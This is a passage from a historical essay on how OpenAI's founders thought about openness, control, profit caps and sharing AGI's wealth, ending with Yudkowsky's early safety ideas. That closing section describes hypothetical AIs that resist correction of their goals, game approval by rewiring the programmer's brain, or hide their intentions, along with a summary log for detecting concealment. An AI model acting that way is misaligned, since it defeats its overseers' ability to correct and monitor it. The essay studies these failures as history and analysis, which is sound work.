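The founders originally limited the third part with the word "safely". OpenAI's website now has the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The ending is "as is possible safely" in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, and in the copy of Brockman and Sutskever's press release (2015) in *OpenAI Announced*. It is unclear when "safely" disappeared, but the shorter wording was already in circulation six days after the launch.

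Musk and Altman explained the third part to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that some people wanted a few AIs and others wanted many, and that many was probably better. Levy asked what would happen if Dr. Evil used OpenAI's work. Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

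Sandberg had argued for a similar kind of society over the Sysop in 2001, and Altman's answer has the same weakness, that a single attack might kill everyone. It also assumes that the AIs are roughly equal. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, made this assumption explicit in draft replies to a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but he did not claim that OpenAI had all the answers.

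### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Within a week of the launch, Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, objected that the founders were worrying about the wrong threat. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. People who worried about AI had hoped that all the best researchers would join Dr. Good. But if she publishes her designs before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a superintelligence at once, so open research lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon that happens.

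The argument depends on a fast takeoff. Alexander described an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In that case, people would not have time to get their own AIs and use them to keep one another in check.

Alexander's argument also depends on superintelligence being hard to control. He complained that Levy and Altman both talked about "using" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. He thought people should celebrate if Dr. Evil managed to control the first one, because that would be more control than they had any right to expect.

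Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if takeoff was slow and AIs were easy to control. But he saw little to fear in that world. Microsoft had once seemed likely to take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it. A government could also break up a company that became too powerful. This is the weaker half of his case, because a government that relied on one company's AI might find it very hard to break that company up.

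On 2 January 2016, someone not named in the released emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's post, with a warning that openness might increase the danger. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher who had left Google to become OpenAI's research director, replied within an hour. He summarised the argument about a fast takeoff without disputing it, and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

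The founders therefore still promised to share the benefits, but they no longer treated openness as a permanent protection. Around the time of the launch, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In the answers he drafted in March, Brockman did not mention recruitment. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

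This left a gap in the theory, because people can use AI to keep a powerful AI in check only if theirs is about as good. If OpenAI kept its best science to itself, it could still give the public medicines, money or access to a program running on its own computers, but none of these would help anyone resist OpenAI.

In 2015, Altman presented open AI as a way to stop any one company from getting too far ahead, but he later found a different use for openness. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which became public through the trial and is reproduced in Willison (2026), he proposed releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

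### Billions of dollars

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He thought large computer clusters were well worth having, but less important than those ideas. OpenAI then began training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and found that the training needed far more computing power than the company had expected.

In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that it had become possible to make hundreds of chips work efficiently on the same experiment, so an experiment could be a hundred times larger without taking longer. Before that, he said, a rich company could run more experiments than a university, but not much larger ones. He attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

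He gave Musk a budget the following month, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When experiments took longer, researchers found it hard to keep everything in their heads and improve on them, so the speed of the hardware limited what they could discover. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips for training and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. Its spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, but he had reason to believe that AGI would ultimately take "less than $10B in hardware".

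Sutskever did not explain how he arrived at this figure, and his colleagues soon expected to need more. According to OpenAI's later account, the founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. In December 2018, Musk told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". At that rate, they would have spent $10 billion within a few years.

Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps by getting exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. This made sense for a small laboratory that was afraid of Google, but no laboratory can have an overwhelming advantage if AI is evenly distributed. Sutskever wrote that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The founders still wanted a future that was good for everyone, but now planned to secure it by being ahead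 when AGI arrived.

A week later, Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a path in three stages: OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company working on AI and hardware from 2018, and then a government project, with the date given as "??". The founders had not mentioned such a handover when they launched OpenAI and did not promise one afterwards.

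### Avoiding an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017, Musk and the others agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. They then spent about six weeks arguing over who would control it. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported to Musk in August that Brockman and Sutskever might accept him having nearly full control at first. But they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, and that power over the company would be spread out after two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage the two men to start their own company.

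On 13 September, he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected the board to grow quickly to twelve or sixteen people. On a board of sixteen, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, the least he would accept.

The same proposal required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new board member. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a newcomer, so Musk's four could have kept their majority indefinitely. He may not have noticed this. He wrote that he was very tired and that, in his experience, boards of sensible people almost never fought over a vote. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, as OpenAI's proposed new form.

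Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms. On 20 September, they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control of OpenAI would mean for the world. They had not seriously considered the implications of success because expecting it had seemed "so hubristic". They now saw that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge.

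Musk had argued that they would always have the power to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it would be foolish to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

They were uneasy about Altman too. They did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years.

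Musk ended the talks nine minutes later and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

These emails changed the founders' theory of how to keep AGI good for everyone more than the decision to raise money did. In 2015, the founders had mainly feared an AGI that belonged to someone else. By the time of the emails, two of them saw that their own project could produce the dictator it was supposed to prevent. They still wanted power to be widely shared, but they had begun to look for safety in how OpenAI was governed rather than in giving everyone an AI.

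### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the evidence at the 2026 trial included Brockman's private notes. Some suggest less lofty motives. In September 2017, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics" (Fortune, 2026). At the trial, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

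The notes do not prove that Brockman's fear of a dictatorship was insincere. He had already told Musk in the September email that money had influenced him, and people can want both to be rich and to keep AGI away from a dictator. But preventing a dictatorship is a better argument in a negotiation than wanting to be rich, so the emails alone probably understate the role of money.

The notes from November are more damaging. Brockman and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if they became a public benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers quoted him as concluding that they truly wanted such a company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* includes more of the notes, which also record a discussion of letting Musk pursue the work inside Tesla.

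In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk saying of his plans for control that he had not thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman was Musk's opponent and was testifying years after the negotiations, so the 2017 emails are better evidence. In them, Musk demanded control at the start and wrote that this would change quickly, but the proposed rules would have let him keep it.

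### The Charter

In January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, had just sent him figures showing that Google had submitted far more papers to a leading conference than any other institution. When Musk asked him what made sense, Karpathy replied that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete. The founders had hoped in 2015 that open research would prevent one company from dominating. Karpathy warned that continuing to publish might instead help Google, the company most likely to dominate, because it could copy each advance and run it on far more computers.

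Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose profits could pay for the research, and Musk agreed. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February.

Brockman instead told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". It should also make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. He believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

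Altman sent Musk a draft of a public Charter in early April, and OpenAI published it soon afterwards. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft had said "creative work", so the final version set a broader test, much like Gubrud's test of 1997. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power unduly. It also said that it expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, as Sutskever had said privately two years earlier.

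OpenAI's most unusual promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This would remove the pressure on laboratories to cut corners. It would also leave one project in the lead, helped by its strongest rival, which is closer to DeepMind's hope for a single project than to the many competing AIs that OpenAI's founders envisioned in 2015. The founders no longer thought everyone needed to have AGI at the same time, as long as whoever built it first was careful and shared the benefits.

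But OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project was careful enough. The obvious other project in 2018 was DeepMind, and Musk had helped to start OpenAI because he did not trust DeepMind. The founders left the details to "case-by-case agreements", which two laboratories would have to negotiate when each had the most to lose. Each would also need to know how close the other was to AGI, which companies usually keep secret.

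The promise remained part of OpenAI's public case for some years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented it as one of the safeguards in OpenAI's structure. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not repeat it, and said only that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

### A cap on profit

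OpenAI still needed the money. Its leaders considered raising it by selling digital tokens to the public, but members of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk thought the sale would ruin OpenAI's credibility. By March 2018, Altman was working on a way for a few large companies to invest, with a limit on how much they could earn.

A year later, OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, and most of the staff moved to it. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The founders expected AGI to produce vastly more than the company would owe investors. For example, if the company had $1 trillion to distribute and the investors' caps came to $10 billion, the nonprofit would get 99 percent.

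The cap on investors' returns would do little if OpenAI became only a successful software company, because an investor whose money grew fiftyfold would never reach it. The founders had designed it for a world in which AGI made its owners richer than any company had ever been, where it would have limited their wealth.

The founders relied on the nonprofit to limit the investors' power. Its board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could own a stake. Directors with a stake could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their money. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel everyone's shares if that was necessary for safety.

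Altman wrote in the draft he sent Musk that OpenAI had considered becoming a for-profit but had been "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". OpenAI left this out of the published version and said instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

OpenAI was vague about how it would make money. It planned to work on new technology instead of commercial products, and hoped to decide how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. In May 2019, Altman told Connie Loizos of TechCrunch in an on-stage interview that he had no idea how OpenAI would earn revenue (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). He had made investors a soft promise that once OpenAI had a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to pay them back. The audience laughed, and he said he really believed it.

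DeepMind's founders had planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and Altman's answer applied the same plan to OpenAI's own finances. It fits the theory behind the cap on investors' returns, since a machine that can do most valuable work should be able to earn money. It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI, though the founders had once thought they would act better without one. OpenAI now took money from investors, but the nonprofit kept control and its claim to most of the gains.

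### What became of the nonprofit's control

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues who were also dissatisfied with its direction, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023. OpenAI's founders had started it because they did not trust an existing laboratory with AGI, and now some of its former members were competing with it. This spread power among several companies, but it also raised the risk of the race that the Charter was supposed to prevent.

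The nonprofit's board tested its authority in November 2023 by firing Altman. Sutskever, who had questioned Altman's motives in 2017, was one of the directors who fired him. Sutskever and Brockman had once told Musk that, close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not do so and keep the company together. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

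OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation like the one Musk had registered eight years earlier. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about a quarter of the shares. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns.

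The nonprofit still has control on paper, but it is no longer entitled to nearly all the wealth that AGI might produce. If the company had $1 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would get about $250 billion under the new terms, rather than the $990 billion in the earlier example. If OpenAI succeeded only modestly, the nonprofit would do better than under the old terms, because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps.

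In 2024, OpenAI also cut nearly everything from its official mission statement except the goal of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, pointed out that the word "safely" was gone and linked its removal to the restructuring. The mission in the Charter did not include that word either, so the change is smaller than it seems, although the Charter follows its mission with detailed promises about safety.

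In his principles of April 2026, published shortly before the trial, Altman restated the old fear that a handful of companies would control superintelligence. He wrote that the alternative was for people to hold power in a decentralised way, which he wanted. He planned to achieve this by putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" and by making key decisions about AI through democratic processes. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he did not propose a variety of competing providers. In 2015, he had expected people to be able to take OpenAI's work and build on it themselves. A customer who uses an AI on OpenAI's computers has much less independence, because OpenAI can change the AI or turn it off.

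The trial began in Oakland at the end of April. Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

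The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose, because the first question on their form was about the deadline, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

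## How were wealth, work and power to be shared afterwards?

OpenAI's capped-profit company limited investors' returns from AGI, but its founders did not say how the nonprofit would divide the rest. Most early success scenarios were just as vague. Writers promised that everyone would benefit, and many expected machines to do most of the work, but few explained how people without jobs would support themselves. Those who went into detail were mostly academics rather than people building AGI.

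### The promise to share

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should build a superintelligence only to benefit everyone and to serve ethical ideals that most people share. He hoped that researchers and companies would adopt it voluntarily at first, and that governments might later make it law.

In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to work out what governments, companies and investors should aim for. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of their work, gives two reasons for sharing the wealth. The first is that everyone would face the danger and so should get part of the reward. The second is that sharing might cost almost nothing, because 0.00001 percent of output could be enough to give every human an income of $40,000.

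Paying $40,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $320 trillion, so for that percentage to cover it, the world economy would have to be about 30 million times its present size. At today's size, the same percentage would give each person less than a cent. The argument may hold long after an intelligence explosion, but the payments would not help someone who loses a job while the economy is still roughly as big as it is now.

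In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California to agree on 23 principles. Principle 14 is that AI should benefit as many people as possible, and principle 15 is that the prosperity it creates should be shared broadly. Principle 23 adds a few words to Bostrom's common good principle, so that superintelligence must benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Musk and Hassabis signed the principles. A California resolution, which LegiScan reproduces, later repeated all 23.

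Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told the Future of Life Institute (2018) that he wanted people to agree, before they knew which person, company or country would have AGI first, that it was not a private good. Another of the institute's interviews includes the point that most people were comfortable with this idea at the time, but might feel differently once they had the power themselves.

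Greene's reasoning also explains why the principles were easy to sign. They don't specify how much should be shared, who would pay, or how they would be enforced. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* objects that principles 14 and 15 could mean subsistence welfare for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for others. A company could give people just enough for food and shelter, keep the rest, and still claim to have shared the benefits broadly.

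### What a company would owe

Bostrom had suggested in the same book that a company could promise to give humanity all its profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. He thought companies might agree because almost none of them would ever have to pay.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, turned this into a detailed proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). It would work like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. It measures profit as a share of the world's annual output, so that inflation and ordinary growth would not trigger the clause. A company would start to owe money when its profits passed 0.1 percent of that output.

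Suppose that an invented company, Brightwater, makes a profit of $3 trillion in a year when the world produces $100 trillion:

| Slice of Brightwater's profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| Next $900 billion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| Remaining $2 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $400 billion |
| Nothing in this slice | Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

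Brightwater owes $409 billion, nearly a thousand times what the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. But divided equally among eight billion people, that is only about $51 each per year. Under Bostrom's simpler version, Brightwater would owe $2 trillion, or $250 per person. Even a company that earned 30 percent of world output would owe only about $1,500 per person under the Oxford rates.

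O'Keefe and colleagues did not insist on equal shares. They suggested paying for retraining, or for useful activities that the market doesn't pay for, such as community service. If Brightwater's payment went only to 100 million people who had lost their jobs, each would get about $4,100 a year, which would help but would be too little for most people to live on.

The low rates made the clause easier for companies to accept. The researchers imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and estimated that the promise would cost it about $650 million in present value. Discounting the payments at their chosen rate of 10 percent a year gives closer to $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either. They also argued that directors could legally make such a promise, because courts judge a decision by what it was worth when it was made. They compared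 the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him over $5.3 billion before tax.

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing the profits instead might be better overall, but thought it would be easier to persuade a few companies than to win a political majority. A company could also send money abroad, while most taxes stay in the country that collects them. They worried more about companies using accounting tricks or loopholes to avoid paying, and admitted that the clause could not by itself stop a company determined to break its promise.

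*Democratising AI* (2023) gives another reason to share AI companies' profits. The companies train their systems on the results of centuries of human work and creativity, so the profits could repay some of it. *Democratising AI* still describes the clause as a proposal, four years after the Oxford paper.

The Windfall Clause is the most precise early plan for sharing wealth, but it does little to share power. Brightwater would keep 86 percent of its profits and all of its control over the AI that earned them. If it became richer than most governments, it might decide for itself whether to keep paying.

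### A thousand dollars a month

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Altman announced that Y Combinator would fund a study of basic income, a regular payment people receive whether or not they work. He expected technology to eliminate many jobs while creating huge wealth, and thought the United States would eventually need some version of basic income. He wanted to know whether people with a guaranteed income would play video games all day or make new things.

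The main study ran from November 2020 to October 2023. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024), researchers recruited 3,000 people from cities, suburbs and rural areas in Illinois and Texas. They chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison. In the sample, 58 percent were employed, 57 percent were parents and 32 percent had a disability, according to the Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that the payments cost almost $40 million, of which OpenAI provided $24 million.

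In July 2024, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues published their first results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They found that people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, or some eight working days a year, and that their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower. Recipients spent more, mostly on everyday goods and services. They were no more likely to finish a degree, although younger recipients may have studied more. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not after that.

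The nonprofit OpenResearch began its basic income study during the pandemic, when unemployment was very high, according to Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It*. Recipients in both groups worked more over the three years as jobs returned, but the group with the larger payment increased its work by less. OpenResearch stressed that the money gave people more choice about where to live and what to do, but could not cure a chronic illness or make up for a lack of childcare.

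These results suggest that $1,000 a month would not make most people give up work. They are useful for planning for the years when AI has taken some jobs but left many others. They are also much better evidence than a founder's guess about how people would respond, because researchers assigned the payments at random and compared large groups.

The study's results reveal much less about a world after AGI. Participants could choose to work, and they had good reason to keep their skills and contacts because they knew the payments would end after three years. Someone whose skills no employer will ever need again is in a different position. The early results also did not cover children or other household members, as University of Chicago Urban Labs points out. Yet a child who grows up expecting never to have a job might be affected most.

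The study also could not test what happens when a whole country receives the money, because a thousand recipients can't noticeably change rents, wages or elections. OpenAI and the other funders had agreed in advance to pay, so the study did not address who would pay after AGI or whether anyone could force them to. Giving $12,000 a year to all eight billion people would cost $96 trillion a year, almost all of the world's output in the Brightwater example.

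### Tegmark's twelve futures

Tegmark offered a wider choice of societies in *Life 3.0* (2017), in which he described twelve possible futures without endorsing any of them. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them, and they fall roughly into five groups by who holds power:

- People share the world with uploads and cyborgs, meaning people who are partly machine. In the "libertarian utopia", superintelligences live there too, and property rights keep the peace. In the "egalitarian utopia", nobody owns property and everyone has a guaranteed income.
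- A superintelligence has the final say. It may be a "benevolent dictator" with strict rules, a "protector god" that hides its influence, a "gatekeeper" that only prevents another superintelligence, or a "zookeeper" that keeps some unhappy humans around.
- Humans control a superintelligence, the "enslaved god", and can use its wealth and technology well or badly.
- Machines replace humans, either as "conquerors" or as "descendants" whom people regard as worthy heirs.
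- Nobody builds a superintelligence, because a surveillance state forbids it, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys itself first.

The libertarian and egalitarian utopias offer the clearest economic alternatives. In the libertarian utopia, machines make goods so cheaply that land becomes far more valuable than almost anything else. Landowners can live comfortably by selling or leasing some of their land to the machines, but people who own nothing have no such income. The egalitarian utopia solves this by abolishing property, so nobody's income depends on inherited wealth.

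Tegmark described daily life in most detail for the benevolent dictator scenario. A superintelligence divides Earth into sectors with different laws and bans violence, weapons and rival superintelligences everywhere. A person can spend a week learning physics in the knowledge sector, go to a party in the hedonistic sector at the weekend and then recover at a beach in the wildlife sector. Disease and poverty no longer exist. People have no say in what humanity does next, and some are unhappy because they want more children than the rules allow, dislike the surveillance or find their lives meaningless.

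Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked readers which of twelve futures they preferred and published the answers of the first 14,866 as a running tally. He also asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it and whether a personal AI helper should be conscious. Of the published questions, only the one about futures dealt with income or ownership. Respondents had chosen to take part, often because they were interested in his book, so even a large majority of them could not show what the public wanted.

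A later survey of 2,000 American adults is a better guide to public opinion, though it came from the same organisation and dealt mainly with safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI. Most did not want anyone to develop human-level AI until its makers could prove it safe and controllable.

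### Hanson's economy of copied people

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed economic forecast from this circle. An "em" is an emulated brain, or upload. Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to scan and copy human brains before anyone worked out how to design an equally capable AI. He then used ordinary economics to predict what would follow, down to where ems would live and how they would organise their work. He presented this as a forecast, not a recommendation.

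His central argument is that competition among copies pushes wages down until they barely cover an em's computing, energy and cooling. An employer who needs another lawyer can copy the best one available for the price of the hardware, and somebody will make another copy as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand very productive people, and they work most of the time. An em with a short task can make a temporary copy to do it, and the copy may end or retire a few hours later.

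In Hanson's scenario, ordinary humans can no longer earn a living from work, so how they fare depends much more on what they owned before the change than on how hard they work. Some become extremely rich, because Hanson expected the economy to double about every month. At that rate, $10,000 in investments that kept pace would grow to about $41 million in a year. Someone who had only a salary would have to depend on family, charity, insurance or the government, and might starve without them.

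Companies have built AI without copying brains, so most of Hanson's details about em life do not apply, but his argument about wages still could. If a company can run another copy of a program that does a lawyer's whole job, no human lawyer can charge much more than the cost of running it. Unlike Hanson's ems, today's AI systems cannot earn wages or own property, so the income from their work goes to the companies that own or use them. That could concentrate wealth more than in Hanson's world, where billions of workers are poor but paid.

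### Did the founders leave this for later?

The charge that early AGI researchers neglected how to share the gains is fairest against DeepMind's founders. Their two-step plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, gave no rule for dividing what AGI produced. OpenAI's founders did more by capping investors' returns and paying for much of the basic income study, but they never connected the two by saying how the nonprofit's wealth would reach people.

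Yudkowsky deliberately put the question off. Under CEV, his plan for an AI to act on what a wiser humanity would want, the programmers were not meant to choose how people lived. Other founders could reasonably argue that nobody can design an economy around a machine that does not exist yet. A detailed plan from 2010 would probably have got a lot wrong.

The founders put off the question of how to share the wealth, but they still had to decide who owned their companies. Ownership determines who gets the profits unless somebody changes the rules. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014. OpenAI took on investors in 2019 and removed the caps on their returns in 2025. Each decision made the wealth harder to share later, because more people had a legal claim to it.

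In 2026, Hassabis, who expected AGI around 2030, began pressing others to plan for it. At Davos, he criticised governments and economists for not grasping how much would change, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships*. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he was being deliberately provocative to make them treat the issue more urgently. He told a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) audience that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. In a July post that Reece (2026) quotes, he asked what "new economic models" would help everyone thrive once scarcity had ended.

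His company had also started to work on answers. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) weighed eleven policies by how well they would protect people's welfare and democratic power, and by how practical they were. A related paper with the same title compares 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, under which the state pays people with low incomes and the payment shrinks as they earn more. For example, if the basic payment is $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 gets another $7,000. The tax would replace part of a lost wage, and people would still be better off taking a job. But they would keep only half of each extra dollar, so some would probably work less. Unlike the Windfall Clause, a negative income tax requires a government that can still tax the companies with the money.

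Legg, who had written about funding safe AGI in 2009, turned to its economics in *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which separated the skill of individual AI systems from their ability to work together. The distinction could matter a great deal for power. Companies usually stop growing when coordinating more people becomes too expensive, but a company whose AI systems coordinate cheaply might keep growing until it does the work of a whole industry.

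Imas expects AI's effects to show up in wages before employment. If so, unemployment could stay low while AI held down wages, and a better early sign might be labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay rather than to owners as profit. In American businesses outside farming, that share was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. But it has been falling since about 2000, so AI cannot explain most of the decline.

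## How did the plans for making AGI safe change?

Plans for sharing the wealth from AGI assumed that its makers could get it to do what they wanted. In 2001, Yudkowsky hoped to achieve this by designing an AI's goals by hand. By 2008, he thought the makers would need something close to a mathematical proof that the AI would keep those goals. By 2020, many of the field's newer researchers were training real systems on human judgements and studying what went wrong.

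### Goals that could be mistaken

*Creating Friendly AI* deals with a problem with any fixed set of goals. Suppose an AI has three goals and a programmer decides to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will then pursue only the other two. This is worse by its current goals, so it tries to stop the programmer.

Adding a goal of pleasing the programmers does not help. Yudkowsky showed why with a story about a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The result depends on the design:

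- An AI with fixed goals decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It refuses correction, because correction would mean fewer copies.
- An AI that wants the programmer to be satisfied with its goals accepts the correction, then plans to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied with anything.
- An AI that treats his words as evidence of what a sane programmer would want agrees to change, but it has already converted the American Midwest.
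- An AI that also remembers having been wrong before asks him what he meant before it does anything.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself. He called this central idea "external reference semantics". Someone who guesses that a rock weighs five kilograms has no reason to avoid weighing it. Similarly, an AI that is unsure what Friendliness requires has a reason to listen to people who know more about it.

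He worked through the probabilities with 100,000 possible worlds. In 90,000 of them a certain action is Friendly, so the AI starts out 90 percent confident that it is. The programmer would wrongly object to the action in only 9 of those worlds, and would rightly object in 9,000 of the 10,000 where it is not Friendly. If the programmer does object, the AI's confidence drops to 0.1 percent, because the action is Friendly in only 9 of the 9,009 remaining worlds.

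Yudkowsky saw that this could fail if the AI treated the programmer's approval as the goal itself instead of as evidence about the goal. It could then get approval by any means available. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one", he wrote. The AI needed a concept of Friendliness separate from the signals people gave it, and he had no working program with one.

He also wanted a way to catch an AI that was hiding something. A full "flight recorder", which would let programmers reconstruct everything the AI had ever thought, was too expensive for the institute. The "poor man's" version would store a readable summary of the AI's thoughts where the AI could not change it. If an intention to hide something showed up in the summary, it would be on record before the AI could act on it.

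### What Yudkowsky rejected

In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right, "not even close". He did not list the parts he had dropped, and he still saw the foundations of coherent extrapolated volition in the theory. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

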